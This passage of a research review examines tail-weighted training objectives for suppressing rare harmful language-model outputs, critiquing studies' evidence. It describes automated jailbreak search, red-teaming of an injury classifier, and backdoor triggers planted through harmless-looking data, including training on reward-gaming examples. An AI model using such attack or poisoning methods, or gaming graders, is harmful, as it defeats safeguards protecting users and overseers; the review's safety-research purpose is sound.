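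On passages from real books in the MUSE benchmark, a score for word-for-word recall fell from 0.60 with ordinary NPO to 0.55 with the worst-half objective and 0.52 with the tilted objective. A model that had never trained on the passages scored 0.14. Tail weighting therefore reduced recall, but most of the unwanted memory remained.

These results all concern facts and passages that the model initially recalled very reliably. By contrast, a model may seldom show a rare harmful behaviour even on the prompt that triggers it, and the behaviour's loss could then be among the lowest in the forget set. Shao and colleagues also give no separate figures for the facts that were hardest to forget, so it isn't clear how much their method helped with those.

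### Worst groups in preference data

In the main early experiment on preference data, Ramesh and colleagues tested group robust preference optimisation on opinions rather than harm. They used survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question and country, the preferred response was the country's most common answer, and the rejected response was another answer chosen at random. The prompt named the country, so the model could learn different answers for different groups.

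Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small model, with identity preference optimisation. This method resembles direct preference optimisation, but it pulls the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of always rewarding a larger difference. Across five random seeds, the group-robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy on its worst group than the ordinary version. The paper shows these gains only in plots, so their exact size is hard to judge.

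Training gave more weight to the two groups on which the model had performed worst from the start. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. The model's difficulty with them would then have had little to do with rarity, since Japan had the most data and even the smallest group, China, made up 12% of the total.

The two versions in this comparison differed in more than the weighting rule. The group-robust version used twice the learning rate, and its training schedule depended on the worst group's loss, while the ordinary version's depended on the average loss. Ramesh and colleagues used the best settings they found for each method, which is fair for deciding which method to use but makes it harder to say why one did better.

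In synthetic tests with 300 preference pairs, fixed weights based on group size did nearly as well as group DRO when two groups differed only in size. When one group was also harder to learn, group DRO had a clearly lower worst-group loss. Fixed weights can correct for a known imbalance in the data, so the advantage of group DRO's adaptive weights lies mainly in finding groups that are difficult for other reasons. But in some tests, the group-robust version of identity preference optimisation had a lower worst-group loss than the ordinary version and still chose worse actions.

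Later work on preference data has often used DRO for a different purpose. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) assumes that the noise in the data is in the human preferences and trains against the worst plausible error in them. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes related methods for corrupted preference data. *TPO* (2026) is designed to handle changes in preferences, prompts and the mix of groups together.

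Robust preference losses can make a rare harmful response harder to remove. Direct preference optimisation suppresses a rejected answer by widening the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers, and the robust loss in *TPO* adds a penalty that stops this gap from growing without limit. The penalty is sensible if the label might be wrong, but if the rejected answer really is dangerous, the model could be more likely to produce it than it would be without the penalty.

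## Do they reduce harm when the model is trained on its own responses?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on responses it has just sampled, so a harmful response can enter training even if nobody put it in a dataset. Several groups have given the worst of these responses more weight, and by their own measures, worst-case scores mostly improved. But those scores usually cover the worst tenth of responses or more, the groups often used the same automatic scorer for training and testing, and none of the experiments measured a failure as rare as one in 1,000 responses.

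### Keeping the worst responses in each batch

Chaudhary and colleagues update the model on the lowest-scoring responses in each batch. A model trained only on its failures may never learn to produce good responses, because the exact CVaR gradient only makes responses in the tail less likely and ignores the rest. For example, if the model writes a polite reply to a prompt that usually draws abuse, the reply scores above the tail's threshold, so training discards it instead of making it more likely.

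To avoid this, they start from a model already fine-tuned on positive examples and shrink the tail gradually, a schedule they adapt from earlier work by Greenberg and colleagues on risk-averse reinforcement learning:

1. For the first 30 updates, train on all 128 responses in the batch.
2. Then drop the highest-scoring responses at a steady rate. In the film-review task, this removes about one more response every two updates.
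3. For the last 5% of training, keep only the worst fraction α. This is 40% for film reviews (52 responses) and 20% for comments from Wikipedia discussion pages (26 responses).

The film-review run has 194 updates, so only the last ten or so use the final setting. Training keeps an average of about 73% of the responses over the run. Even at the end, a response in the tail counts only 2.5 times as much as it would in the plain average, so this is a mild form of tail weighting.

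The updates also penalise bad responses less than the exact CVaR gradient would. The training program uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy gradient method that compares each response's reward with a learned prediction of that reward. The program then adjusts the differences to average zero. The least bad of the selected responses can therefore become more likely, even though all of them scored poorly.

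Each run samples about as many responses as there are training prompts, so the model answers most prompts only once. The lowest scores in a batch therefore tend to come from hard prompts, such as the opening of a scathing review. A rare bad response to an ordinary prompt can also enter the tail, but only if the model writes it on its one attempt.

In their test, Chaudhary and colleagues also defined the tail by prompt. They scored the openings of test texts, selected those below a cut-off, and averaged the scores of the model's continuations. The selected openings were not rare. For film reviews the cut-off was −2.5, and about 7% of the 25,000 test openings scored below even −2.8. For the toxicity tasks it was +5, on a scale where higher means less toxic. If this scale is the classifier's log-odds, as it appears to be, the tail includes every opening that the classifier rates as more than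 0.7% likely to be toxic.

| Task and model | Runs per method | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Risk-averse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | 3 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 3 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (web text), GPT-2 | 3 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | 1 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

*Average score on hard prompts, where higher is better, with standard deviations across runs.*

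The largest gain, 0.72 on film reviews, is also the least certain, because with three runs of each method it is only about twice its standard error. The toxicity gains are smaller but much more consistent. If they are read as changes in log-odds, the typical odds of a toxic continuation fell by about 30% on Wikipedia comments and 24% on web text. These are modest reductions in a common harm, in a model (GPT-2) with only 117 million parameters. GPT-J has six billion parameters, but its single run hit the time limit after covering only 70% of the training data.

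### Did the extra weight on failures make the difference?

The risk-averse models also had higher average scores. In the GPT-J run, the mean score over all prompts rose from 1.01 to 1.24, while the score on hard prompts rose by 0.40. In one run on web text, the overall mean rose from 4.29 to 4.58. This is odd because ordinary reinforcement learning is meant to maximise the average. If it scores lower on that average, it has either not finished training or stayed closer to the reference model than necessary.

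Both explanations are plausible. Training made only about one pass through the prompts, and further updates achieve little on prompts where the model already does well. Giving poor responses more weight in each update could speed up learning enough to raise the average too, which fits the earlier argument that reweighting helps most when training is short. If so, a longer run with the ordinary objective might catch up.

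The risk-averse models may also simply have moved further from the reference model. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a fixed text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on positive film reviews, and Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the model was making more aggressive adjustments. Lowering β in ordinary reinforcement learning would also allow larger adjustments, but they do not report the natural control, which is an ordinary run with β set to give the same perplexity.

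The paper's tests of different settings are consistent with this. Reducing α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward on film reviews from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Starting to shrink the tail after one update instead of 30 made little difference, with a reward of 1.62 and a perplexity of 47.0. The full-batch period at the start may therefore matter less than the argument for it suggests. But the tail still shrank gradually in that run, so the result doesn't show what happens if training uses only the worst responses from the beginning.

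### A separate tail for each prompt

Liu and colleagues come closer to testing the response tail itself. Their method samples many responses to each prompt, learns a threshold for the worst fraction α, and gives the model α as an input. They trained the model at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested it at the levels in between. At each test level, they sampled 64 responses to every prompt and averaged the scores of the worst fraction α, which is 13 responses at α = 0.2.

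The tasks were film reviews, toxic web text and harmful requests in 19 categories. For the harmful requests, a separate model trained on human judgements rated the harmfulness of each response, and the reported score is that rating with its sign reversed. The results below are for Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, averaged over five runs. "Hard selection" is the method of Chaudhary and colleagues.

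| Training method | Harmful requests: worst 20% / worst 80% | Toxicity: worst 20% / worst 80% | Positive film reviews: worst 20% / worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard selection, α = 0.9 | 5.57 / 8.74 | 0.292 / 0.094 | 0.29 / 0.89 |
| Hard selection, α = 0.1 | 8.48 / 9.14 | 0.105 / 0.086 | 0.66 / 0.79 |
| Learned threshold, α given as input | 8.54 / 9.19 | 0.105 / 0.083 | 0.67 / 0.90 |

*For harmful requests and film reviews, higher is better. For toxicity, lower is better.*

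The experiments don't include ordinary reinforcement learning as a baseline, but training at α = 0.9 is close to it. Lowering α from 0.9 to 0.1, which trains for the worst tenth of responses, cut the average toxicity of the worst fifth by almost two-thirds. On film reviews, the same change lowered the average over the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79, a trade-off one would expect from a tail-weighted objective. On the other two tasks, it improved both measures.

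Changing α in a single trained model had a similar effect. On harmful requests, the average score of the worst 20% was 8.48 when the model received α = 0.22 and 6.12 when it received α = 0.46. Both results come from the same training process, so differences in learning rate or training length can't explain the gap.

The learned threshold adds little safety in these figures. Hard selection trained for α = 0.2 scored 8.58 on harmful requests, compared with 8.54 for the model that takes α as an input. Liu and colleagues also trained the learned-threshold method at one fixed level at a time and report that it then beat hard selection in most cases, though they show this comparison only in plots. The method's clearer advantage is that one model replaces several, with about 1% more parameters.

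Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with one another. The film-review score is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. For hard selection at α = 0.9, the worst 60% of responses average 0.69 and the worst 80% average 0.89. If both averages describe the same responses, those between the two cut-offs would have to average

(0.8 × 0.89 − 0.6 × 0.69) / 0.2 = 1.49

which is impossible. The averages might come from different samples or training runs, but such a large discrepancy makes the comparison with α = 0.9 less reliable.

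The results for larger models raise a similar problem. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments with Pythia-2.8B, which has 40 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. On harmful requests, all 20 of its scores for hard selection are exactly 0.05 higher than the corresponding Pythia-70M scores. On film reviews all 20 are 0.01 higher, and on toxicity all 20 are better by 0.005. For Llama-3.1-8B, tested only on harmful requests, 18 of the 20 scores are 0.11 higher than those of Pythia-70M, and the other two are 0.12 higher. Scores from separately trained models of such different sizes would hardly ever differ by a constant. Unless there is an innocent explanation, such as an error in preparing the tables, the results for the larger models can't count as independent confirmation.

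### What should replace a limit on expected cost?

A developer can also separate harmlessness from helpfulness. Safe RLHF, a method by Dai and colleagues, trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on judgements of harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, write its objective as

maximise: average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference), subject to average cost ≤ τ

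As with a limit on average degradation, very safe responses can offset harmful ones.

Chittepu and colleagues replace the limit with a comparison of whole cost distributions. Let Q(q) be the cost that a fraction q of a model's responses stay at or below, so Q(0.99) is the point where the worst 1% begins. The new model's costs are "stochastically smaller" than those of the reference model if its Q(q) is no higher at any q. This is first-order stochastic dominance. Since it is difficult to enforce directly, they require instead that

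average over q of w(q) × max(Q_reference(q) − Q_model(q), 0) ≥ κ

The weights w(q) can be equal, or larger for the worst responses. CVaR, for example, gives weight only to the highest fraction of costs.

With equal weights, this requirement is less strict than its name suggests, because only the places where the new model is better count towards it. Suppose the reference model's cost is always zero, and the new model has a cost of −12 on 95% of responses and +200 on the rest. The left-hand side is 0.95 × 12 = 11.4, which satisfies a requirement of 10. The average cost is −1.4, so this model would fail Safe RLHF's limit of −10.

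In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, where the reference model's average cost is about zero, κ is 10 and τ is −10, any model that satisfies Safe RLHF's limit also satisfies the equally weighted requirement. This is because the improvements at different q add up to at least the fall in average cost, which also subtracts the values of q where the model got worse. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee requires the model to no longer be worse at any q, which they say typically happens as training converges. CVaR weights on the worst 5% would rule out the example, since the left-hand side of the requirement would then be zero.

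The training method estimates Q from the costs of sampled responses and uses a smooth approximation to obtain a gradient. Each response receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus for every estimated quantile its cost does not exceed, so a response with a very high cost receives almost no bonus. With CVaR weights, only the high quantiles carry a bonus, so making safe responses even safer does not increase their bonus. Training increases the bonuses if the requirement is not met.

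They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, with two responses per prompt and three runs of each version. They used the cost model that had guided training to measure the share of safe responses to test prompts. They also ran HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests not used in training, and had GPT-4o-mini choose the less harmful of two responses.

| Weights on the quantiles | Safe responses, by the cost model | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / lose |
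|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% ± 5 | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| CVaR | 97% ± 0 | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | 28% / 52% / 20% |
| Power | 96% ± 1 | 30% / 49% / 21% |
| Linear | 94% ± 3 | 34% / 37% / 29% |
| Wang distortion | 96% ± 0 | 25% / 50% / 26% |
| One high quantile only | 88% ± 10 | 40% / 29% / 32% |

About 7% of Safe RLHF's responses were unsafe, compared with 3% with CVaR weights. The version with equal weights is the better control because it differs from the CVaR version only in the weights. About 8% of its responses were unsafe, but its results varied so much between runs that the exact size of the gain from CVaR is uncertain.

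Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version did worse on average cost but better on cost in the tail, and both differences were several times the variation across runs. A uniformly safer model would have improved on both, so this is the clearest sign in these experiments that tail weighting changed which responses improved. The CVaR version's responses were also less helpful according to the reward model, whereas the exponential and power versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

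On HarmBench, the power version won 30.4% of comparisons and lost 20.7%, with little variation between runs. The exponential version had a similar lead. For CVaR, the difference between wins and losses was within the noise, and the equal-weight version lost slightly more often than it won. These results from an outside judge are some evidence that weighting the tail helps, but the benefit is small and depends on the weights.

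### Applying the risk measure to every token

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, replace Safe RLHF's expected cost with a nested risk measure. At every step of the response, their method applies CVaR, or an exponential formula like the tilted loss, to the future cost after each possible next token, where an ordinary method would estimate the average. A token that usually leads to harmless text can then still have a high estimated cost if a few continuations are very harmful.

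Unlike the methods above, this method trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It first trains the model for helpfulness, then trains the result for harmlessness, and then averages the parameters of the two models. The harmlessness step uses the direct preference optimisation loss with an extra term. At each position in a response, the method computes the logarithm of the ratio between the helpful model's probability and the new model's for every possible next token, then applies the risk measure to those values.

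In theory, these ratios stand in for the cost, just as log-ratios stand in for the reward in direct preference optimisation. In practice, the extra term mostly responds to large shifts away from the helpful model. Information about harm still comes from the preference pairs, so if no pair contains a particular harmful response, the risk measure receives no direct information that it is harmful.

Zhang and colleagues tested harmlessness with 83 prompts written to provoke harmful responses, and used DeepSeek-R1, a separate language model, to score the responses. They report competitive average scores and a narrower spread than other methods. Risk aversion should narrow the spread. But if each prompt gets one response, even 83 harmless responses would rule out only failure rates above about one in 28.

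The other test, R-Judge, has 569 recorded interactions. The version with CVaR raised recall, the share of harmful interactions correctly flagged, from 64% to 81%, and specificity, the share of harmless interactions correctly passed, from 40% to 49%. A similar stepwise method based on average cost reached 83% recall but only 23% specificity. These results measure how well a model recognises harm in a conversation, which is weak evidence of how often it would cause harm itself.

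### When the same scorer trains and tests the model

Chaudhary and colleagues tested their models with the same classifiers that had supplied the rewards, and so did Liu and colleagues in their main results. Any remaining failures are therefore likely to be ones the classifiers miss.

A model can also get a high score from the classifier with a continuation that doesn't make sense in context. One test prompt in the film-review task called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse GPT-2 model continued with "was fantastic and I loved". The sentiment classifier scored this continuation 0.69 and the ordinary model's more mixed one −1.50. By this measure the risk-averse model handled a hard prompt well, although its continuation contradicted the rest of the review.

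A large change in the score for harmful requests does not necessarily mean a large change in danger. Liu and colleagues show four responses to a person who wants to poison their boss, one at each test level. The scores fall from 4.53 at α = 0.2 to −2.29 at α = 0.8, yet all four responses begin by refusing and none contains instructions. The lowest-scoring one suggests that any attempt should have professional supervision, which is a bad answer but far less serious than giving instructions.

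As a check, Liu and colleagues used a separate language model, Gemma 4, to score safety from 0 to 10. On harmful requests, the model trained with hard selection for the exact test level beat the learned-threshold model in 52% to 56% of comparisons. The learned-threshold model beat the untrained model every time. They did not use this judge to compare training at α = 0.1 and α = 0.9, so the check provides no independent evidence on whether a smaller α makes the model safer.

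### How rare were the harms?

A failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses could disappear without a visible change in most of these scores. Suppose such a failure scores ten points below every other response to the same prompt. It makes up 0.5% of the worst 20% of responses, so it lowers their average by 0.05 points. In the experiments on harmful requests, that average had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points between training runs. The failure would also be absent from 94% of the sets of 64 responses.

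The number of training responses also limits how much the model can learn about rare harms. In the film-review experiment, GPT-2 wrote about 25,000 responses during training. If each response had a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a particular kind of abuse, that abuse would have about a 22% chance of appearing at all during the run. Liu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of eight prompts in every update, and made 10,000 updates with the Pythia models, for a total of 2.56 million responses. The same abuse would appear in about 26 of them. Training on the worst 10% of responses, the smallest tail they used, would give each appearance ten times its usual weight, but the model would still have only a few dozen chances to learn from the abuse, spread across thousands of updates that were mostly about other things.

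## What if the rare failure does not appear in the training batches?

No weighting rule can give more weight to a failure that isn't in the batch. If a model fails once in 100,000 responses, about 1% of 1,000-response batches will contain a failure. In the other 99%, the mean, tilted and CVaR objectives all train on harmless responses and differ only in how they weight them.

Even a failure that does appear in a batch may get little of the training weight. Suppose one response in 10,000 is harmful and CVaR averages over the worst 20%. If every harmful response scores below every harmless one, harmful responses make up 0.0001 / 0.2, or 0.05%, of the tail. In a batch of 1,000, the tail holds 200 responses. About nine batches in ten contain no harmful response, and the tenth usually has one in its tail, alongside 199 mediocre answers that are perhaps curt or slightly off the point. Nearly all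 of the training signal therefore goes to improving mediocre answers.

Lowering α to 0.01% would in principle leave only harmful responses in the tail. But 0.01% of a batch of 1,000 is less than one response, so the training program would have to use the single worst response, which is harmless nine times out of ten. The developer needs much larger batches, or a sampling method that produces failures more often than ordinary sampling from the model.

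### Sampling where the failures are

In the standard CVaR method, only a fraction α of the trials contributes to each update, which makes the gradient estimate noisy. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) proved that sampling directly from the tail would cut the variance of that estimate to at most α times its former value, a reduction of at least a hundredfold at α = 1%. Sampling this way over-represents bad cases, so they use importance weighting, which rescales each trial's contribution as in the importance sampling described earlier.

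In one of their tests, an agent crosses a maze by a short route or a long one. A guard stands on the short route in 20% of episodes and takes 32 points on average, so the expected loss from crossing there is only 6.4 points. In the worst 5% of crossings, the agent loses an average of about 76 points to the guard, while reaching the goal earns 16. During training, a sampler learns to make the guard appear more often and take more points. With this sampler and the gradually shrinking tail that Chaudhary and colleagues later borrowed, the agent learned to take the long route, which it never did with the standard CVaR method. The sampler relies on the maze's developer knowing which settings to vary, but a language model has no setting that raises the rate of an unknown failure.

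A rough guess about where failures lie can be enough. *Online Learning 2*, a post about an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, considers a system that can practise on simulated catastrophes before deployment. The developer draws practice inputs from a guessed distribution, which must contain "a grain of truth", meaning that it gives dangerous inputs at least some fixed fraction of their true share of the risk. The number of trials needed depends on the quality of the guess, not on how rare catastrophes are. If one ordinary prompt in a million is dangerous, but one in 50 of the guessed prompts is, about 150 guessed prompts will include a dangerous one 95% of the time.

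The proof assumes that the guess holds for every policy the system might adopt, that failures during practice do no real harm, and that at least one available policy carries no risk of catastrophe. The post calls these requirements "very tricky to meet". The methods below are different ways to get a good enough guess.

### A second model that looks for bad responses

Zhao and colleagues train a model to do the guessing. Their method, RePULSe (October 2025), is the variant that sought out low-reward outputs in the two-token experiment described earlier. It trains two language models side by side. The proposal model starts as a copy of the main model and learns to write responses that score badly. Ideally it would write each response with a probability proportional to

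target = main model's probability × exp(−t × reward)

The exponential gives more weight to responses with low rewards, and the first factor gives more weight to responses that the main model might produce. Zhao and colleagues generally got the best results with t between 5 and 30. Suppose the main model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 tries, and harmful responses score two points below harmless ones. At t = 5, the exponential multiplies the weight of harmful responses relative to harmless ones by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so harmful responses make up 69% of the target.

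For each prompt, training repeats these steps:

1. Sample several responses from the proposal model.
2. Weight each response by its target value divided by the proposal model's probability for it, and scale the weights to sum to one.
3. Use the weighted responses to move the proposal model closer to the target.
4. Sample several responses from the main model and compute an ordinary policy gradient update.
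5. Update the main model with that gradient plus a second term, which lowers the log-probability of the proposal model's responses in proportion to their weights.

Step 2 corrects for the biased sampling. If the proposal model in the example writes harmful responses 10% of the time, it produces them a thousand times too often, so the division cuts the weight of each one by a factor of a thousand. One harmful response among nine harmless ones then gets 69% of the weight, as in the target. Without the correction, odd texts that only the proposal model writes would also influence training. With the four or five samples per prompt that Zhao and colleagues used, the correction is only approximate.

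If the loss of a response is minus its reward, the second term in step 5 estimates the gradient of the tilted loss, up to a constant. For the main model's responses to one prompt, that gradient is 1/t times the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over the target. RePULSe therefore optimises the mean reward together with a tilted loss, and the proposal model only makes the tilted part easier to estimate.

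This makes two of the baselines especially informative, because both emphasise the tail without searching for it. One replaces the reward with reward − c × exp(−t × reward), which hardly changes high rewards but makes low ones much lower. It is similar to the tilted loss without the logarithm. The other keeps RePULSe's target and weights but draws all its samples from the main model.

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on two small models, trained on 20,000 prompts that mixed ordinary requests with ones meant to provoke harm. SmolLM-135M wrote up to 20 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B up to 100. A response counted as bad if the reward model scored it below a strict cut-off. Sampling from two models takes about twice the computation, so they gave the baselines twice as many updates.

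RePULSe still offered a better trade-off between average reward, including the KL penalty, and the frequency of bad responses. For SmolLM, this advantage appeared only at the lowest frequencies of bad responses. The results were similar when measured by the average reward of the worst 0.01% of SmolLM's responses and the worst 0.3% of Llama's. These tails are much more extreme than those in the earlier reinforcement learning experiments. But with 50,000 test responses per SmolLM run, the worst 0.01% is only five responses per run, or about 50 across ten runs. The paper shows the comparisons only as plots. The reward model that guided the training also decided which responses were bad.

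An automated attack that appends a short string to the prompt also succeeded less often against models trained with RePULSe, though Zhao and colleagues tried it on only ten prompts.

They also tested a variant closer to some CVaR training. It applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the bad samples, comparing each one with the average of the bad samples. This made the least bad samples more likely, and the main model quickly learned to write bad responses. Chaudhary and colleagues' method has a milder form of the same risk because it also compares poor responses with one another.

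RePULSe has two limitations that matter for rare failures. First, the search leaves fewer updates for the main model, so RePULSe worked best when training was close to finished. With a weaker KL penalty, which makes training take longer, it fell far behind baselines that had twice as many updates. Second, the proposal model starts as a copy of the main model, so it first has to come across a bad response. If slightly rude replies score slightly lower, it can progress from those to abusive ones. It can't reach a dangerous response this way if that response resembles nothing else the model writes. Zhao and colleagues also expect the search to be harder when the original model already behaves well.

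### Searching for prompts that cause failures

RePULSe trains on the prompts it is given. *Adversarial training* instead searches for prompts or other inputs on which a model fails, adds them to the training data and trains again. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early test of this approach for rare failures. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues) used a language model to continue short pieces of fiction and a classifier to block any continuation that introduced an injury. Injuries stood in for catastrophes, and the aim was to let none through.

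The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote examples that it wrongly passed. A language model then paraphrased those examples, and finally contractors rewrote texts with a tool that suggested word changes to lower the classifier's score. The final training set had 166,210 examples, about 11% of which came from these attacks.

Deliberate search was far cheaper than random sampling. Redwood Research estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by chance would take 30,000 labelled examples and cost about $10,000. A contractor using the tool found one in 13 minutes for about $8. The tool explains little of that difference, since contractors without it needed only 20 minutes. The two figures also measure different things, because contractors could write continuations that the language model would hardly ever produce.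 *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't establish how often the failure occurs.

Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, to 26 minutes with the tool and 44 minutes without it. But in a random sample of about 100,000 texts, 2,447 contained injuries, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of them. The failure rate on these texts did not visibly fall after adversarial training, although there were too few misses to detect even a halving.

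In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published in September 2022, Redwood Research said the tone of its first account of the project had been "too positive". One researcher took only about 40 minutes to construct a text in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, but to which the classifier assigned a 0.10% probability of injury. Redwood also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' examples without becoming more reliable on other texts.

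The contractors' instructions probably contributed, because Redwood had asked them to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. They mostly produced borderline cases, such as a hint that someone's throat had been slit the day before. A tail-weighted objective would not have helped with the exploding eyes, because the training data contained no examples that extreme. Redwood suggested rewarding contractors for more severe failures and retraining much more often. Frequent retraining requires a way to find failures using few resources, and *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resources needed to find sufficiently varied failures as a key bottleneck in repeated cycles of finding failures and retraining.

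More recent work automates the search. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that earlier methods focused on the worst small changes to each training prompt but covered too few kinds of prompt. A model could resist an elaborate attack and still comply when the same request was rephrased in the past tense. To widen coverage, they start from a harmful response and use a diffusion language model to generate prompts that might lead to it. For each harmful behaviour, they generate 1,000 prompts and keep the 16 that work best against the model they are training. They then train the model to refuse these prompts even under the most damaging small changes to each prompt's numerical representation.

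They tested the result on 100 harmful requests with five kinds of attack, and counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded. For Llama3-8B the results were:

| Adversarial training | Broken by the generated-prompt attack | Broken by any of five attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Worst-case changes to the original prompts | 88% | 88% | 46% |
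| Generated prompts without worst-case changes | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| Both | 32% | 36% | 46% |

In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the best earlier method left 77% of the requests broken. On Qwen2.5-14B, the combined method left 18% broken, compared with 75% for the best alternative. Increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from one to 16 reduced the success rate of the generated-prompt attack on Llama3-8B from 54% to 22%.

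This attack was also the most successful against the other adversarially trained models, and it uses the technique that produced the new training prompts. The lead over earlier methods therefore comes mostly from resistance to a kind of prompt the model was trained on. The harmful requests in the test came from a different collection, so the model hadn't just memorised them, but an attack unlike any of the five might succeed more often. The improvement also came with a drop in the share of harmless but risky-looking requests that Qwen2.5-14B answered, from 75% to 46%.

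### Failures behind a hidden trigger

Failures that depend on one particular cue are the hardest to find. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a certain trigger, such as a name. If the training prompts never include the trigger, the failure rate on them may be zero, and then no number of sampled responses will reveal the backdoor.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show that such a behaviour can come from data that look harmless. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting examples contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these examples alone never answered in German. A copy trained on these examples plus 100,000 similar lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction, answered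 Michael's ordinary questions in German 72% of the time. It never did so on control prompts with another name or no name.

Their explanation is that in the first dataset the task and the name always occur together, so training can attribute the German to either, and attributing it to the task takes a smaller change to the model. The added lists have the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In a simple regression model of this process, the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

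L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures how similar their tasks are, and a and c describe how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples.

The effect also appeared, more weakly, with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues used examples in which an assistant games the criterion for grading its work, paired with a system prompt that asks it to do so. Developers use such prompts in the hope that a model won't carry the behaviour over to other situations. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's responses under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When the examples made up 20% of a mixture with clean ones,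 the rate was 15.7% under that prompt and 4.5% under a normal assistant prompt. These are the highest rates during each run. The language experiments cover only two small models.

A tail-weighted objective can do little if the failure doesn't appear in the training batches. The German examples are ordinary lists of numbers, so they contain no harmful answer that a high loss could expose. Searching for bad responses to prompts without the trigger wouldn't help either. Searching for prompts might help if prompts close to the trigger produce some of the behaviour. In the misalignment experiment, a prompt that only resembled the trigger raised the rate from 5.0% to about 10%, an increase that could guide a search. Clarke and colleagues didn't test strings similar to the name.

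Once a developer has found the trigger, extra weight may hardly be necessary. If a failure occurs in 72% of responses to a known prompt, almost every small batch of those responses contains it, and the ordinary mean gives a strong signal for correcting it.

### Does search replace tail weighting?

Searching for failures lets training measure their effect more reliably, but the objective determines how much that effect counts. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 responses and a proposal model raises its frequency to 10%, a batch of 1,000 contains about 100 failures instead of an average of 0.1. If importance weighting then restores the original frequencies, each failure counts as a thousandth of a response, so the weighted total still averages 0.1. The noise in this total falls from about three times the average to about a tenth of it. Under the mean objective, the failure rate still declines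 slowly because the slope is as small as before. A tail-weighted objective can increase the slope, by up to a factor of 1/α for CVaR.

Adding the failures to the training data without correction, as Redwood did, increases both their frequency and their weight. The weight then depends on how many failures the search found rather than on how bad or likely they are.

RePULSe is the best evidence from language models that adding search to tail weighting helps, since it did better than baselines that stressed low rewards without a proposal model. In Greenberg and colleagues' simulated tasks, adding the sampler and the gradual schedule to CVaR training also improved both the average and the worst results. Hu and colleagues' results also favour a combination, because wider search and worst-case training each left 88% of requests broken when used alone, but only 36% when used together. However, their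 method trains on the worst case over small changes to each prompt and takes a plain average across prompts.

None of these experiments tests whether tail weighting adds any benefit beyond search. RePULSe lacks a baseline that keeps the proposal model but uses importance weighting to restore the plain average reward. If that baseline did as well as RePULSe, the benefit would come from finding the failures rather than from giving them extra weight.

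## Does extra weight on hard examples generalise, or does the model memorise them?

Once a developer has found a rare failure and added examples of it to the training data, giving those examples extra weight can correct the failure sooner. But the correction is useful only if it generalises to prompts outside the training set. A large network can fit its hardest training examples by memorising them, and the extra weight then loses most of its effect.

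### Group DRO at zero training loss

Suppose a network fits its training data so well that its average loss is 0.001 on the common group and 0.002 on the rare one. Even if group DRO puts all the weight on the rare group, it can lower that group's loss by at most 0.002. The model may still fail on new examples from the rare group, but the remaining training loss is too small to correct those failures.

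Sagawa and colleagues studied this problem on three classification tasks, each with a misleading shortcut. In Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 edited photographs, most waterbirds appear over water and only 56 over land. In CelebA, the model predicts the hair colour of celebrities in 162,770 photographs, only 1,387 of which show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often signal a contradiction, so the rarest group (1,521 of 206,175 examples) consists of sentences that contain such a word but do follow from the other sentence.

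They fine-tuned ResNet50, an image network, on the first two tasks and BERT, an early language model, on the third. With the usual settings and training to convergence, both the mean and group DRO reached at least 99% accuracy on the worst group in the training data. On new data, the worst group did far less well:

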